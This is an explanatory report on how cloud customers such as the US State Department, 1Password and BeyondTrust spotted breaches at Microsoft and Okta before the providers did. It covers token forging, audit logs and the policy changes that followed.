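# Cloud customers who detected their provider's compromise before the provider did

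## What a cloud customer can see of its provider

Customers have several times noticed a break-in at their cloud provider before the provider did, even though the provider has far more data about its own machines and far more staff to study it. The US State Department, for example, noticed a break-in at Microsoft in June 2023 before Microsoft did.

Customers sometimes detect a provider's compromise first partly because organisations of all kinds often learn of a breach from someone else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the investigations that the Google-owned security firm carried out during 2025. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of them, an outside party alerted it in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%. Those figures do not separate out customers who warned a supplier, so they establish only that outside warnings are common.

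### Tenants and what lies beneath them

Some cloud customers rent machines from the provider and run their own software on them. Others rent finished software, such as email, which the provider runs entirely. In both cases, many customers share the same buildings and networks, and often the same physical computers. Software gives each customer a separate area, called its tenant, with its own users, files and settings.

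A tenant's administrators can see what happens inside it, but not inside other tenants. They also cannot see the things all tenants depend on: the software that divides up the physical machines, the provider's login system, the tools its support staff use, and its engineers' laptops.

Providers describe this arrangement as a split of duties. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) is responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the physical buildings up to the layer that splits each computer into virtual ones. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers its data, applications and user permissions. The split depends on the product. A customer that rents a virtual machine has to patch the machine's operating system, while AWS handles the operating system for a customer that only stores files.

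With finished software, the provider's share of the duties is larger still. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, give an example of how the duties might be divided. The provider alone runs the core login system, guards the secret keys and logs the infrastructure. The customer decides who may open what, and logs activity in its applications. Both have to monitor continuously and respond to incidents. Galluzzo and Regenscheid concede that government agencies cannot always see enough of outside services to spot a threat there.

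If someone breaks into the provider's systems, most of the direct evidence is in records that the customer never receives. At best, the customer can see the effects in its own tenant.

### How logging in works, and how an intruder skips it

An intruder who has got into the provider's part does not need to break down the walls between tenants if he can pose as one of a tenant's users. The way people log in to cloud services makes this possible. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the usual process in six steps, which look like this for an employee who wants to read her email:

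1. Her browser asks the mail service for her mailbox.
2. The mail service sends the browser to a separate login system.
3. The login system looks up what proof this mailbox requires, and asks her for it.
4. She types her password and perhaps a code from her phone, and the login system issues a token, which is a string of characters.
5. Her browser hands the token to the mail service, which checks that it is genuine and that she may open this mailbox.
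6. The mail service lets her in.

A session token is a string that a user's browser stores and sends with each request, so that she doesn't have to retype her password for every message. Until the token expires, the mail service treats anyone who presents it as that user. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise that identity and access tokens should expire within an hour, although many systems also issue a longer-lived "refresh" token that obtains new ones without another login.

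The mail service did not check her password itself, so it relies on a digital signature to verify the token. The token lists the system that issued it, the user, the service it is meant for and the period in which it is valid. The login system computes the signature from this information and a long secret number, the signing key, and attaches it to the token. Other services can check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to make signatures. The check fails if even one character of the token has been changed.

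Now suppose that a thief copies the session token from her laptop. He can act as her until it expires, and for longer if he has the refresh token too. Her password and phone code are no obstacle, because she has already supplied them. (Some services tie a token to one device, which does stop this.)

A thief who copies the signing key can forge a token for any user the key covers and present it without anyone logging in. The provider never issued the token, but its signature is valid, so a service that checks only the signature will accept it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, compared signing keys to a provider's crown jewels in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), because whoever holds one can grant himself access to anything in the key's domain, which may be a single customer or a whole service. Galluzzo and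 Regenscheid want providers to replace a key that serves many tenants every 30 days, and a key that serves one tenant every three months, so that a stolen key soon stops working.

A provider can catch forged tokens by keeping a list of every token it issues and looking each one up before accepting it. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Google had rebuilt its login system to work like this as far as possible. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, a central look-up has tended to slow down very large systems and seldom works between separate organisations, which is why signatures that any service can check by itself became so popular. A customer cannot run the look-up because only the provider has the list.

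### What the logs record

An audit log is a record of who did what in a service. A typical entry gives the account, the action, the file or setting involved, the time, and the internet address the request came from. If an intruder uses a stolen or forged token, the entry shows the real user's name, so any sign of the intrusion has to come from other details, such as an unfamiliar address or program, an unusual hour, or an unusually large number of files.

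The provider decides which logs exist, which are on by default and which cost extra. The big providers tend to log changes by default but not reads. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every AWS customer can look up the past 90 days of administrative events, such as the creation of a user or the deletion of a machine, at no charge. AWS's *Logging data events* puts reads of stored files in a separate category that is off by default, and the customer has to turn it on for each type of resource and pay for it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes a similar arrangement, in which logs of changes to settings are always on. Logs of access to data are off by default, except in Google's BigQuery database service, and may add to the bill. Google says this is because these logs can be very large, which is a fair reason, since a busy application may read millions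 of files a day.

A thief can copy data just by reading it, and the default logs will not show him doing so. They may well show him giving himself permission, if he had to. This matters to any customer whose main asset is a file, and AI developers are the extreme case. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model, and many developers keep their weights on rented machines.

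Some gaps remain even when a customer turns on every available log. When one Google Cloud service calls another inside Google's internal production network, the customer's log shows "private" instead of the caller's address. An intruder inside that network could therefore leave entries without an address, the detail that most often gives intruders away. Google Cloud offers a separate log, Access Transparency, which records what its staff do when they access a customer's content. Logs that show a customer when the provider's people or systems access its data are called provider-access logs.

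In mid-2023, Microsoft gave its log of access to individual emails only to customers with a premium licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other providers also charged extra for their more detailed logs. It recommended a minimum standard under which providers would log all access to a customer's business data, including their own access, keep the logs for at least six months, and give them to the customer for free. AWS and Google Cloud currently fall short of this standard by default because they leave logging of reads switched off.

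### How far back the logs go

How far back a customer can look depends on how long the logs are kept. Microsoft keeps its standard audit records for 180 days, up from 90 days for records made before October 17, 2023. Its premium tier keeps the records of its login, email and file services for a year. An add-on licence for each user extends this to ten years, but only for records made after the customer has set up the longer period, so buying it after discovering a breach does not bring back expired records.

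Whether 90 or 180 days is enough depends on how long intruders go unnoticed, which security firms call the dwell time. Mandiant put the median for 2025 at 14 days, which any of these logs would cover, but at 122 days for espionage cases. In at least half of the espionage cases, a customer with 90 days of logs could no longer look up how the intruder had got in. Cases that involved a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days, longer than a full year of logs would cover. Mandiant's clients are not a random sample, and many of these intrusions took place on the victims' own equipment, not in a cloud. But the espionage figure is probably the relevant one for anybody worried about a foreign intelligence service inside a cloud provider.

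### Why the customer sometimes notices first

A single log entry rarely looks like theft, because it usually records something ordinary, such as someone opening a file. To interpret it, the customer needs a baseline, which is a record of normal activity to compare it with. If everyone in a finance department works from Leeds and reads mail in the same program, then someone opening a mailbox from Jakarta in a different program is unusual enough to justify a phone call.

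A customer knows, or can quickly find out, where its own staff are, which gives it an advantage over its provider in spotting a stolen token. The provider has every tenant's logs and more, but it handles requests from everywhere, so a request from Jakarta with a valid token looks normal unless the provider knows that the customer has nobody there. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real cases of token compromise, the only means of detection were monitoring account activity and closely examining logs from the cloud service.

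This advantage mostly goes unused, though. Someone has to build the baseline, write rules that compare new entries with it, and deal with false alarms. The Cyber Safety Review Board was told that few organisations analysed Microsoft's email-access log in any detail, and that smaller ones would find it hard to do so.

### Three questions to ask of each case

"The customer found it first" can describe very different events. Three questions help to tell them apart:

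1. Did the intruder break into the provider itself, or only into a customer's tenant?
2. Who saw the first sign?
3. Who worked out that the provider was the source?

A customer can notice unusual activity by comparing a log with a baseline. Tracing that activity to the provider is much harder, and usually takes the provider's own records or a clue so specific that it leaves no other explanation. A customer that catches someone using its own stolen password, for example, has discovered nothing about its provider.

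Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records with a fictional cloud provider, Northbank. At 3 a.m., the account of a radiographer who works days opens 4,000 records from a foreign IP address. The hospital logs record access and has a baseline of normal activity, so this triggers an alert, and an analyst phones Northbank within a few hours.

The radiographer may have typed her password into a fake login page the week before. In that case, nobody broke into Northbank. The hospital has detected a theft from itself, so the third question does not arise.

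Alternatively, a thief may have copied Northbank's signing key. The hospital's log of reads could contain exactly the same 4,000 entries. The hospital still saw the first sign, but it may well spend the next few days searching the radiographer's laptop, which is clean. Northbank solves the case when an engineer checks the list of tokens the company has issued and does not find this one.

Suppose instead that the hospital created the account for Northbank's backup tool rather than for a person, with a random password that it gave to Northbank and stored nowhere else. If a stranger logs in with that password, the hospital has strong grounds to conclude that the password leaked from Northbank, possibly while Northbank's support desk is still advising the hospital to check for phishing.

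Another Northbank customer, a clinic across town, had its records stolen the same night. It had never turned on read logging, and it learned of the theft three weeks later from Northbank's letter.

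## The State Department and the forged Microsoft tokens, 2023

In June 2023, the US State Department noticed odd activity in its mailboxes and told Microsoft. A Chinese espionage group was forging tokens with a Microsoft signing key and using them to read government email. Microsoft took ten days after State's report to work out that the intruders had one of its keys.

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's March 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its main rivals and several victims. Microsoft called the attackers Storm-0558 at the time. The group has been active since about 2000, and security researchers link it to the 2009 break-ins at Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of the secrets behind RSA's SecurID login codes. It therefore had a long record of targeting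 login systems, which give access to many accounts at once.

### The 2016 key

Microsoft runs two login systems, one for consumers with personal Outlook.com or Hotmail addresses and one for organisations such as companies and government departments. Each signs its tokens with its own keys. The key that Storm-0558 used dated from 2016 and belonged to the consumer system, so it should not have worked for State Department accounts.

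Microsoft should also have retired the 2016 key long before. The NIST draft guide allows such a key to be used for 30 days, and this one was seven years old. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had automated key replacement in its system for organisations, but engineers still replaced keys by hand, and infrequently, in the consumer system, which was designed more than 20 years earlier. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to this manual process and stopped replacing consumer keys. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March, but put it off. It also had no alert for ageing keys. In 2023 its services still accepted signatures made with the key, although its login system was no longer supposed to sign anything with it.

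The pause is understandable, since every customer notices an outage and an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. But Microsoft left the pause in place for two years without finishing the automation that would have made it unnecessary.

An old consumer key should still have opened only consumer mailboxes. It opened others because of a change that began in September 2018, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). Customers wanted applications that worked with both consumer and enterprise accounts, so Microsoft began to publish the public keys of both login systems in one place. A service could then no longer tell from a valid signature alone which system a token came from. It also had to check that the key was the right one for that kind of account. Microsoft documented this requirement but did not add the check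 to the code library that developers used to verify signatures. When the mail team switched to the shared list of keys in 2022, its developers assumed that the library performed all the necessary checks.

With the key and this flaw, the intruders could get at a government mailbox as follows. The details come from a technical analysis that Microsoft (2023) published on 14 July:

1. They wrote a token that named the mailbox's owner and signed it with the consumer key.
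2. They presented it to Outlook Web Access, the version of Outlook that runs in a browser. It found that the signature was valid and did not check what kind of key had made it.
3. Once in, they asked for a further token for Exchange Online, the mail service behind Outlook.
4. When they needed a new one, they handed in an old one. A second design flaw allowed this, so they could keep renewing their access.
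5. They ran scripts that used these tokens to list folders and download emails and attachments.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Storm-0558 could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The group chose 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The mailboxes included those of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, who sits on the House Armed Services Committee. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group kept its list of targets short to reduce the chance that someone would notice. If so, most Microsoft customers escaped because the group was not interested in them, and their own defences made little difference.

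### How State noticed

State's security team relied on MailItemsAccessed, a Microsoft log that records when a user or program opens items in a mailbox and includes an ID for the program. In June 2023 the log came only with a premium licence. State had bought the government version of that licence, called G5. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had done the same.

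The team had three years' experience of strange access to mailboxes. After buying the log, it used it to list every program that normally opened mail at State. It then wrote rules that raised an alert when something departed from the pattern, such as an unfamiliar program opening a mailbox or a familiar one starting to behave differently. The team called one of its custom rules "Big Yellow Taxi".

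On Thursday 15 June, State's security staff noticed anomalies in access to its mail systems. On Friday, the Big Yellow Taxi rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, so the team classed it as a moderate event. The team still investigated, and contacted Microsoft that day, at the start of a holiday weekend.

The log entries contained an unfamiliar program ID. In July 2023, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, reported in a joint advisory, *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online*, that this program did not normally open mail in the affected agency's systems. They knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

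A list of programs suited State better than a list of places would have. A foreign ministry has staff in nearly every country, so mail traffic from an unexpected city means little. Storm-0558 also sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to blend in. But only so many programs have a reason to open a diplomat's mailbox, and an employer can write them all down. (An AI developer could in principle keep a similar list for the programs that read its weights.)

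By Monday 19 June, with help from CISA, the National Security Agency and Microsoft, State had confirmed that intruders had accessed six mailboxes. Some belonged to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, a connection that State's analysts had spotted early and used to narrow their search. They later found seven more compromised accounts, one of them by studying the contents of a rented server that the intruders had used.

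State told the FBI on 21 June that the intruders had been in its mailboxes since 13 June. If so, State noticed them within about two days, although the accounts it found later may mean the intrusion began earlier. Other customers had been exposed for much longer. Microsoft dated the start of the campaign to 15 May, but it may have begun before then. The Board heard that the date could simply reflect the limit of Microsoft's records, since the company normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days. Microsoft thought the first malicious activity came soon after the group had set up its servers for the operation, which would support a start in mid-May.

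### Ten days on the wrong theory

Microsoft opened an investigation the same day State reported the problem, and soon recognised servers that it associated with Storm-0558. But it wrongly assumed at first that the group was stealing genuine tokens, most probably with malware on the customer's devices.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which was helping victims there, followed Microsoft's early advice and suspected that the group was stealing tokens from phones and laptops, especially Apple mobile devices. This was a sensible first guess, since stolen tokens are a familiar problem, but the NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could and found nothing useful on them.

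The theory failed when Microsoft's analysts compared the mail service's records with the login system's logs. The mail service was accepting credentials that should have come from tokens issued by the login system, but the logs contained no matching tokens. The analysts first suspected that someone had stolen a key from the system for organisations, but further work led them to the consumer key.

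According to the Board, this happened on 26 June. Microsoft's staff worked through the night, and by the end of the next day they were highly confident that the group had forged its tokens with a stolen key. Microsoft raised the incident to its highest level of urgency, which brought in its senior leadership and board of directors. It drew up 46 hypotheses for how the group had obtained the key, including an insider who had copied it when it was created and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography.

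State had therefore seen the first sign, and Microsoft had identified the source, using records that State could not see.

The Board and Microsoft give different dates for when Microsoft shut the intruders out. The Board says that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before it discovered the forging, and does not explain the order. Microsoft says that it stopped the renewal trick on 26 June and blocked tokens signed with the key in Outlook Web Access on 27 June. It says that it finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the last use of it against the affected consumer accounts on 3 July. Microsoft's version seems more likely, since it is hard to see why it would invalidate a key before suspecting a problem with it. If that version is right, the group could still read organisations' mail for 11 days after State's report, rather than the eight days implied by the Board's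 date.

Almost as soon as Microsoft blocked the key, the group began sending phishing messages to the same victims, which Microsoft took as a sign that the group had lost its access. The group had used an old consumer key, which Microsoft's own systems never used to sign organisations' tokens, so every organisation's token in the logs signed with that key had to be a forgery. This gave Microsoft a reliable way to find the other victims, most of whom only Microsoft could identify.

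### The customers without the log

The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June, a week after State's discovery. At first, Microsoft said the group had got in and taken data on 21 June. Audit logs it later supplied showed that the first access was on 6 June, so the intruders had been reading Commerce's mail for 17 days before the department knew.

Commerce wanted to check for itself what the group had taken and whether it had reached any of the department's bureaus. Microsoft switched on the premium log, but this recorded only activity from then on. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft could not supply the earlier entries because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. Microsoft had some internal records, which it used to track the group. It shared parts of Commerce's audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for,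 but the gaps kept Commerce from making a complete assessment.

The British victims had no premium log either, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft first reported three affected accounts in Britain, then found more. In July it warned 63 prominent people there whom the group had targeted or compromised.

Commerce probably would not have caught the intruders even if it had bought the same licence as State, because the alert came from rules that State had written for its own systems. But the licence would have given Commerce a record of past activity to search on 23 June, once Microsoft had told it about the intrusion.

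People whose personal accounts the group had opened were worse off. They had nothing to search, and although Microsoft warned them by text message, email and pop-up, several told the FBI that they had ignored the warnings as likely spam. Congressman Bacon thought an email advising him to change his password looked suspicious, so he went to his account directly and changed it, but a new password does not stop an intruder who forges tokens. The FBI told him what had happened about a month later, and it eventually arranged for someone to notify every account owner it could identify.

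### CISA's test

CISA tried to reproduce the intrusion to see what traces it left. It could not forge tokens without the stolen key, so it used a test tenant to generate genuine ones in Outlook Web Access, then extracted email through the same interface as the intruders. Investigators later examined the group's own tools and found that CISA's version was accurate except for the forging. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries.

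CISA's test is stronger evidence than State's detection alone, which might have been luck, because it suggests that any customer with the log switched on would have had a record of the theft. That record would not necessarily have looked suspicious. State's alert depended on an unexpected program ID, so a group that appeared under an approved program's ID would still leave entries but might not set off the alert. Storm-0558 may also have been easier to trace than usual. Microsoft told the Board that the group had used better-hidden networks in the past, and that an earlier disruption had probably forced it to use simpler ones.

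CISA ran its test with little help. Microsoft did not yet know the cause and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain, so CISA contacted Microsoft, which then confirmed that it had watched the test.

### Why Microsoft missed it

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It blamed a series of errors, and avoiding any one of several would have changed the outcome. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. If the mail service had checked tokens correctly, the group could have reached only personal accounts. Microsoft also had no alarm for tokens it had not produced, so it learned of the intrusion from a customer.

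Other providers had built defences against this kind of theft, many of them after the 2009 attacks on Google. The Board described three:

- Google's list of issued tokens would not have included Storm-0558's forgeries. Google also replaces keys automatically where possible, and has shortened the life of tokens that it cannot look up.
- AWS gives each user or role its own secret, and the customer's software uses this to derive a narrow key that signs each request. The signature is good for that one action. Someone who copies a signed request can repeat it but cannot use it to do anything else.
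- Oracle requires each tenant to have its own pair of keys, which signs every request. A thief with one tenant's key would not be able to open the others.

Some providers also include their own data in each token, which makes a forgery without it easier to detect. The Board conceded that a careful intruder might notice the data and copy it.

The Board learned about these designs from the companies that built them, which had a strong incentive to look better than Microsoft. Still, it is fairly clear how the designs work and why they would help. Google's list is the most relevant to this case because it would have exposed the mismatch that Microsoft took ten days to find. The AWS and Oracle designs suit software that signs its own requests, and it is less obvious how they would work for a person reading mail in a browser.

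### The theft that Microsoft could not explain

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published what looked like a full explanation of how the group had got the key. It wrote that the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, which contained the key because of a software bug. Engineers did not know this and moved the crash dump from the secure signing environment to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Storm-0558 later broke into the account of an engineer who had access to it. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs that would show the theft, but called this the most probable route.

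Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it several times. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the flaw would also believe that it had fixed it. The Board seems clearly right, since a provider that does not know how it lost one key cannot be sure that it has kept the others. The Board listed the possible loss of other keys as unresolved.

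In its correction, Microsoft said its leading hypothesis was still that staff mistakes had let the key out of the secure environment and that Storm-0558 had obtained it through the engineer's account. The group did break into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. The engineer had come from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and the group had probably compromised the engineer's computer before the purchase. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without detecting the compromise. But no direct evidence connects that break-in with the key. Microsoft linked the two mainly because it knew of no other intrusion by the group. That is weak evidence, because Microsoft had failed to notice this intrusion and could have missed others.

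Microsoft's conduct after it learned of the forging is easier to defend. The Board thanked it for cooperating fully, and the FBI said its help had been critical to identifying the targets and understanding how the group had reached them. Microsoft says it could not give the government a list of victims because the law and its contracts limited what it could share without the victims' consent. It replaced all its consumer signing keys, moved them to the better-protected store it used for organisations, and added the missing check to its code library. In July 2023 it reported seeing no further activity by the group involving its keys.

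In April 2024, Rob Joyce, a Board member and former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, also credited Microsoft with a significant effort to clear out old technology and improve its basic security (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The Board was less reassured. In January 2024, Microsoft had disclosed a separate intrusion in which Russian intelligence officers got into its corporate email and, it later emerged, some of its source code.

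### Free logs

CIO Dive reported that lawmakers publicly rebuked Microsoft for charging extra for the detailed email-access log, and that the company reversed its policy in July 2023. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft promised standard customers that log and more than 30 other types of record previously reserved for premium customers.

The breach probably sped up this change but was not its only cause. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in the same announcement that her agency had been working with Microsoft on the change for over a year, so the talks had begun well before State discovered the breach.

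Microsoft planned to start releasing the new logs in September 2023. Federal agencies without the premium licence were due to get them first, but some were still waiting in late February 2024. In *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook*, ckahsen (2024), a member of Microsoft's federal security team, told those agencies to expect the logs within 30 days. He also warned that the change could increase the data flowing into an agency's security tools as much as tenfold, so agencies should plan for the cost of handling it. Customers still had to turn on the logging of search terms that users entered in email and shared files. Microsoft considered these records critical for tracking intruders, because a search shows what someone was looking for.

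Few customers had State's experience in using such logs, so CISA and Microsoft wrote a manual, the *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook*, which they gave to a limited group first and released to the public in January 2025. It covers how to switch the logs on, feed them into common security tools and search them for signs of advanced intruders. It is meant for organisations with Microsoft's E3 or G3 licences, a step below the one State had, or higher. A customer with an E3 or G3 licence can now get the log that State used without paying for the premium tier, but it still has to work out for itself which programs belong on its list.

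Customers with free logs also depend on the provider to record and keep them, and Microsoft later lost some customers' logs through its own fault.

### What became of the Board's recommendations

In the tenth of its 25 recommendations, the Board proposed a minimum standard of free logging. This went further than anything Microsoft had promised, because it applied to all providers and covered access by the provider itself. Logs of the provider's own access would matter if an intruder used its internal support tools, which might leave no entry in the log of users' activity. Storm-0558 appeared in that log in State's case because it came in as if it were an ordinary user.

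The Board also recommended that providers log all access to their signing keys and keep those records for as long as a key was in use and for at least two years afterwards. Such records might have shown how Microsoft lost the 2016 key. The Board asked CISA to check each year which protections the major providers had in place and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer.

But the Board could only advise, and it was disbanded before it could follow up. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. His memo gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Board was then conducting another inquiry, into a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon, as TechTarget's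 *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* noted. Senators including Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, later urged the department to bring the Board back, according to Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*.

A task force led by CISA was supposed to produce the logging standard. CISA has since shrunk. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that about 1,000 of the agency's workers had left by September 2026. AWS and Google Cloud still fall short of the minimum the Board proposed.

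Lawmakers have proposed replacements for the Board. A bipartisan bill reported in November 2026 would create a cyber and AI review board and strengthen coordination between CISA and technology companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Senator Ed Markey had introduced his own bill in September. His board would have five members, confirmed by the Senate, and could subpoena witnesses, whereas the old Board relied on voluntary cooperation from companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Markey's board would investigate hacks carried out by AI agents against federal systems or critical infrastructure, so a theft like Storm-0558's, by human spies with a stolen key, would probably fall outside its remit.

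## The Okta support breach, 2023

In the Microsoft case, a customer saw the first sign and Microsoft traced it. Three months later, customers of the login company Okta began to notice intruders using their administrators' accounts. One customer, the security firm BeyondTrust, concluded within a day that Okta was probably the source. Okta found the break-in two weeks after BeyondTrust's first report, by searching for an IP address that BeyondTrust had given it.

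Okta runs login systems for other companies and issues the tokens that let their employees into email, payroll and other applications. It had more than 18,000 customers in October 2023, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), the security news site that broke the story. Each customer has its own Okta tenant, whose administrators can create users and change how everyone in the company logs in. An intruder who takes over an administrator's session may reach many of the company's applications.

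### Browser recordings with live tokens

The intruders broke into the system that Okta used to handle support cases and took files that customers had uploaded there. They did not break into the login service, which was separate.

Some of these were HAR (HTTP Archive) files, which record what a browser sends to a website and what comes back. Support engineers use them to retrace faults they can't reproduce themselves. The recording also captures the user's session token, so anyone who has the file can act as that user until the token expires or someone revokes it.

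Okta routinely asked customers for these recordings. Its chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), recommended in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that customers remove any tokens before sharing a recording. This precaution was evidently easy to miss, since three companies that sell security products had sent Okta live tokens.

Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, traced the break-in to a service account (an account meant for software rather than a person) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password ended up saved in that Google account. Bradbury thought the intruders had most likely got them by compromising the Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

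KrebsOnSecurity (2023) later explained that service accounts usually have no second login factor because software cannot approve a login on a phone. It quoted Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, who argued that Okta should have restricted the account in other ways, such as by limiting which internet addresses could connect to it. The criticism seems fair, since a password alone gave access to a system full of customers' tokens.

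The intruders had access to Okta's support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. They accessed files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens in those files to hijack sessions at five of them. The other 129 had almost no chance of noticing the theft, because it left no trace in their own tenants. Even the five could see only what the intruders did with the tokens.

### 1Password's unexpected email

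The first warning came from 1Password, which makes a password manager. A member of its IT team had made a HAR file at Okta's request and uploaded it over hotel Wi-Fi at the end of a company event. In the early hours of Friday 29 September, someone used the session in that recording to enter 1Password's Okta tenant as an administrator. 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023) lists what the intruder did:

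1. He tried to open the employee's personal dashboard, and Okta blocked him.
2. He altered and switched on a connection between Okta and 1Password's Google system. Okta accepts logins that come through such a connection, so it could have given him another way in.
3. He requested a list of 1Password's administrators.

The last request triggered an automatic email to the employee, who had not asked for the list and so alerted the security team. 1Password reported the activity to Okta the same day.

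1Password caught its intruder because a routine notification of his request reached the one person who knew it was false, whereas State had relied on a custom rule and three years of experience. Without that request, the intruder might have stayed unnoticed for longer. Some of his other actions, such as looking through user groups, left no entries in the logs that 1Password could see.

1Password came close to finding the source. Its IT staff made a new HAR file, and its security team loaded the cookies from it into a browser and reproduced the intruder's actions, which showed that the original file alone would have been enough for the attack. The team then checked whether anyone at Okta had opened that file before the attack. Support portal logs supplied by Okta recorded the support engineer opening it only afterwards. 1Password tested the logs by downloading the file from the support case,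 and the download appeared in them.

It therefore ruled out the support engineer, and its leading theory became malware on the employee's laptop. It had doubts, because a scan with a free tool found nothing and the employee's other accounts showed no unusual activity. But the company had already dismissed interception over the hotel Wi-Fi because the connection was encrypted, and Okta's logs seemed to leave few other explanations.

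The test was flawed because 1Password had downloaded the file from the support case, while the intruders had reached it by another route, which produced a different kind of log entry. 1Password could not have known about this difference.

Over the weekend, 1Password removed the Google connection, shortened administrators' sessions and cut the number of its most powerful accounts. The intruder came back early on Monday 2 October and tried to log in through the connection he had switched on, but failed. 1Password still didn't know how he had first got in. *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023) reports that 1Password confirmed Okta as the source late on 20 October, three weeks after the email.

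### BeyondTrust's session without a login

On 2 October, an Okta support agent asked an administrator at BeyondTrust for a HAR file. BeyondTrust sells software that controls and monitors access to sensitive accounts. Within 30 minutes of the administrator uploading the file, someone was using the administrator's session from an IP address in Malaysia linked to an anonymising service.

According to BeyondTrust (2023), the intruder first tried to open the administrators' console but failed, because BeyondTrust had restricted it to company-managed devices with Okta's login app installed. He then tried the main dashboard, where Okta asked for a second login factor. The console restrictions did not apply to Okta's API, an interface that accepts commands from other programs, and he used it to create an account called "svc_network_backup", a name similar to those of BeyondTrust's real service accounts.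 BeyondTrust disabled the account before he could use it.

The log contained several signs of the attacker. The most useful was that it showed the administrator active in Malaysia but recorded no login there. A user normally logs in before doing anything else, but a thief with a stolen token continues a session that began elsewhere, so no login precedes his activity. Looking for this pattern doesn't require a list of every program staff use, such as the State Department had made, but it does require a log of logins and someone to compare it with the other recorded activity.

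BeyondTrust's own monitoring product raised the alert, and the company's account of the incident also advertises that product. However, Okta's timeline confirms the date of BeyondTrust's report and the importance of its evidence.

By 3 October, BeyondTrust had concluded that someone had probably compromised Okta's support system. It had isolated and examined all the systems and accounts connected with the administrator and found no sign of an intruder. The administrator logged in with FIDO2, a method designed to work only on the genuine website, so a fake login page could not have captured the session. The investigators also found the HAR file that the administrator had sent to Okta less than half an hour before the attack. It stood out because staff made such files only in exceptional circumstances.

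The timing was strong evidence that the token had been stolen from Okta. Malware on the administrator's computer could have stolen a token on any day, so an attack just after the administrator had sent one to Okta would have been an unlikely coincidence.

1Password had evidence similar to BeyondTrust's but reached the opposite conclusion, probably because Okta's logs appeared to show that Okta had not been breached. BeyondTrust had not yet seen any logs from the support system when it reached its conclusion.

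### Getting Okta to believe it

BeyondTrust told Okta's support staff about its concerns on 2 October. The next day it asked them to pass the case to Okta's security team, because other customers might also be exposed. BeyondTrust says it then met a member of that team on 11 October. According to Bradbury's timeline, Okta's security team met 1Password and BeyondTrust several times between 2 and 11 October. Both accounts could be right if most of those meetings were with 1Password.

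Okta at first suspected that 1Password had been hit by malware or phishing. Its deputy security chief, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity that Okta initially did not believe BeyondTrust's alert came from a breach of Okta's systems.

This was a reasonable place to start. In July and August, intruders had phoned IT staff at Okta's customers and persuaded them to reset administrators' second login factors. They compromised four customers this way, including the casino company Caesars Entertainment, according to TechTarget's *Okta customer support system breached via stolen credentials*. They also used administrators' accounts to tamper with login settings, and 1Password and Okta's support staff noted the resemblance. A provider with 18,000 customers must hear about many stolen accounts, most of which probably have nothing to do with the provider.

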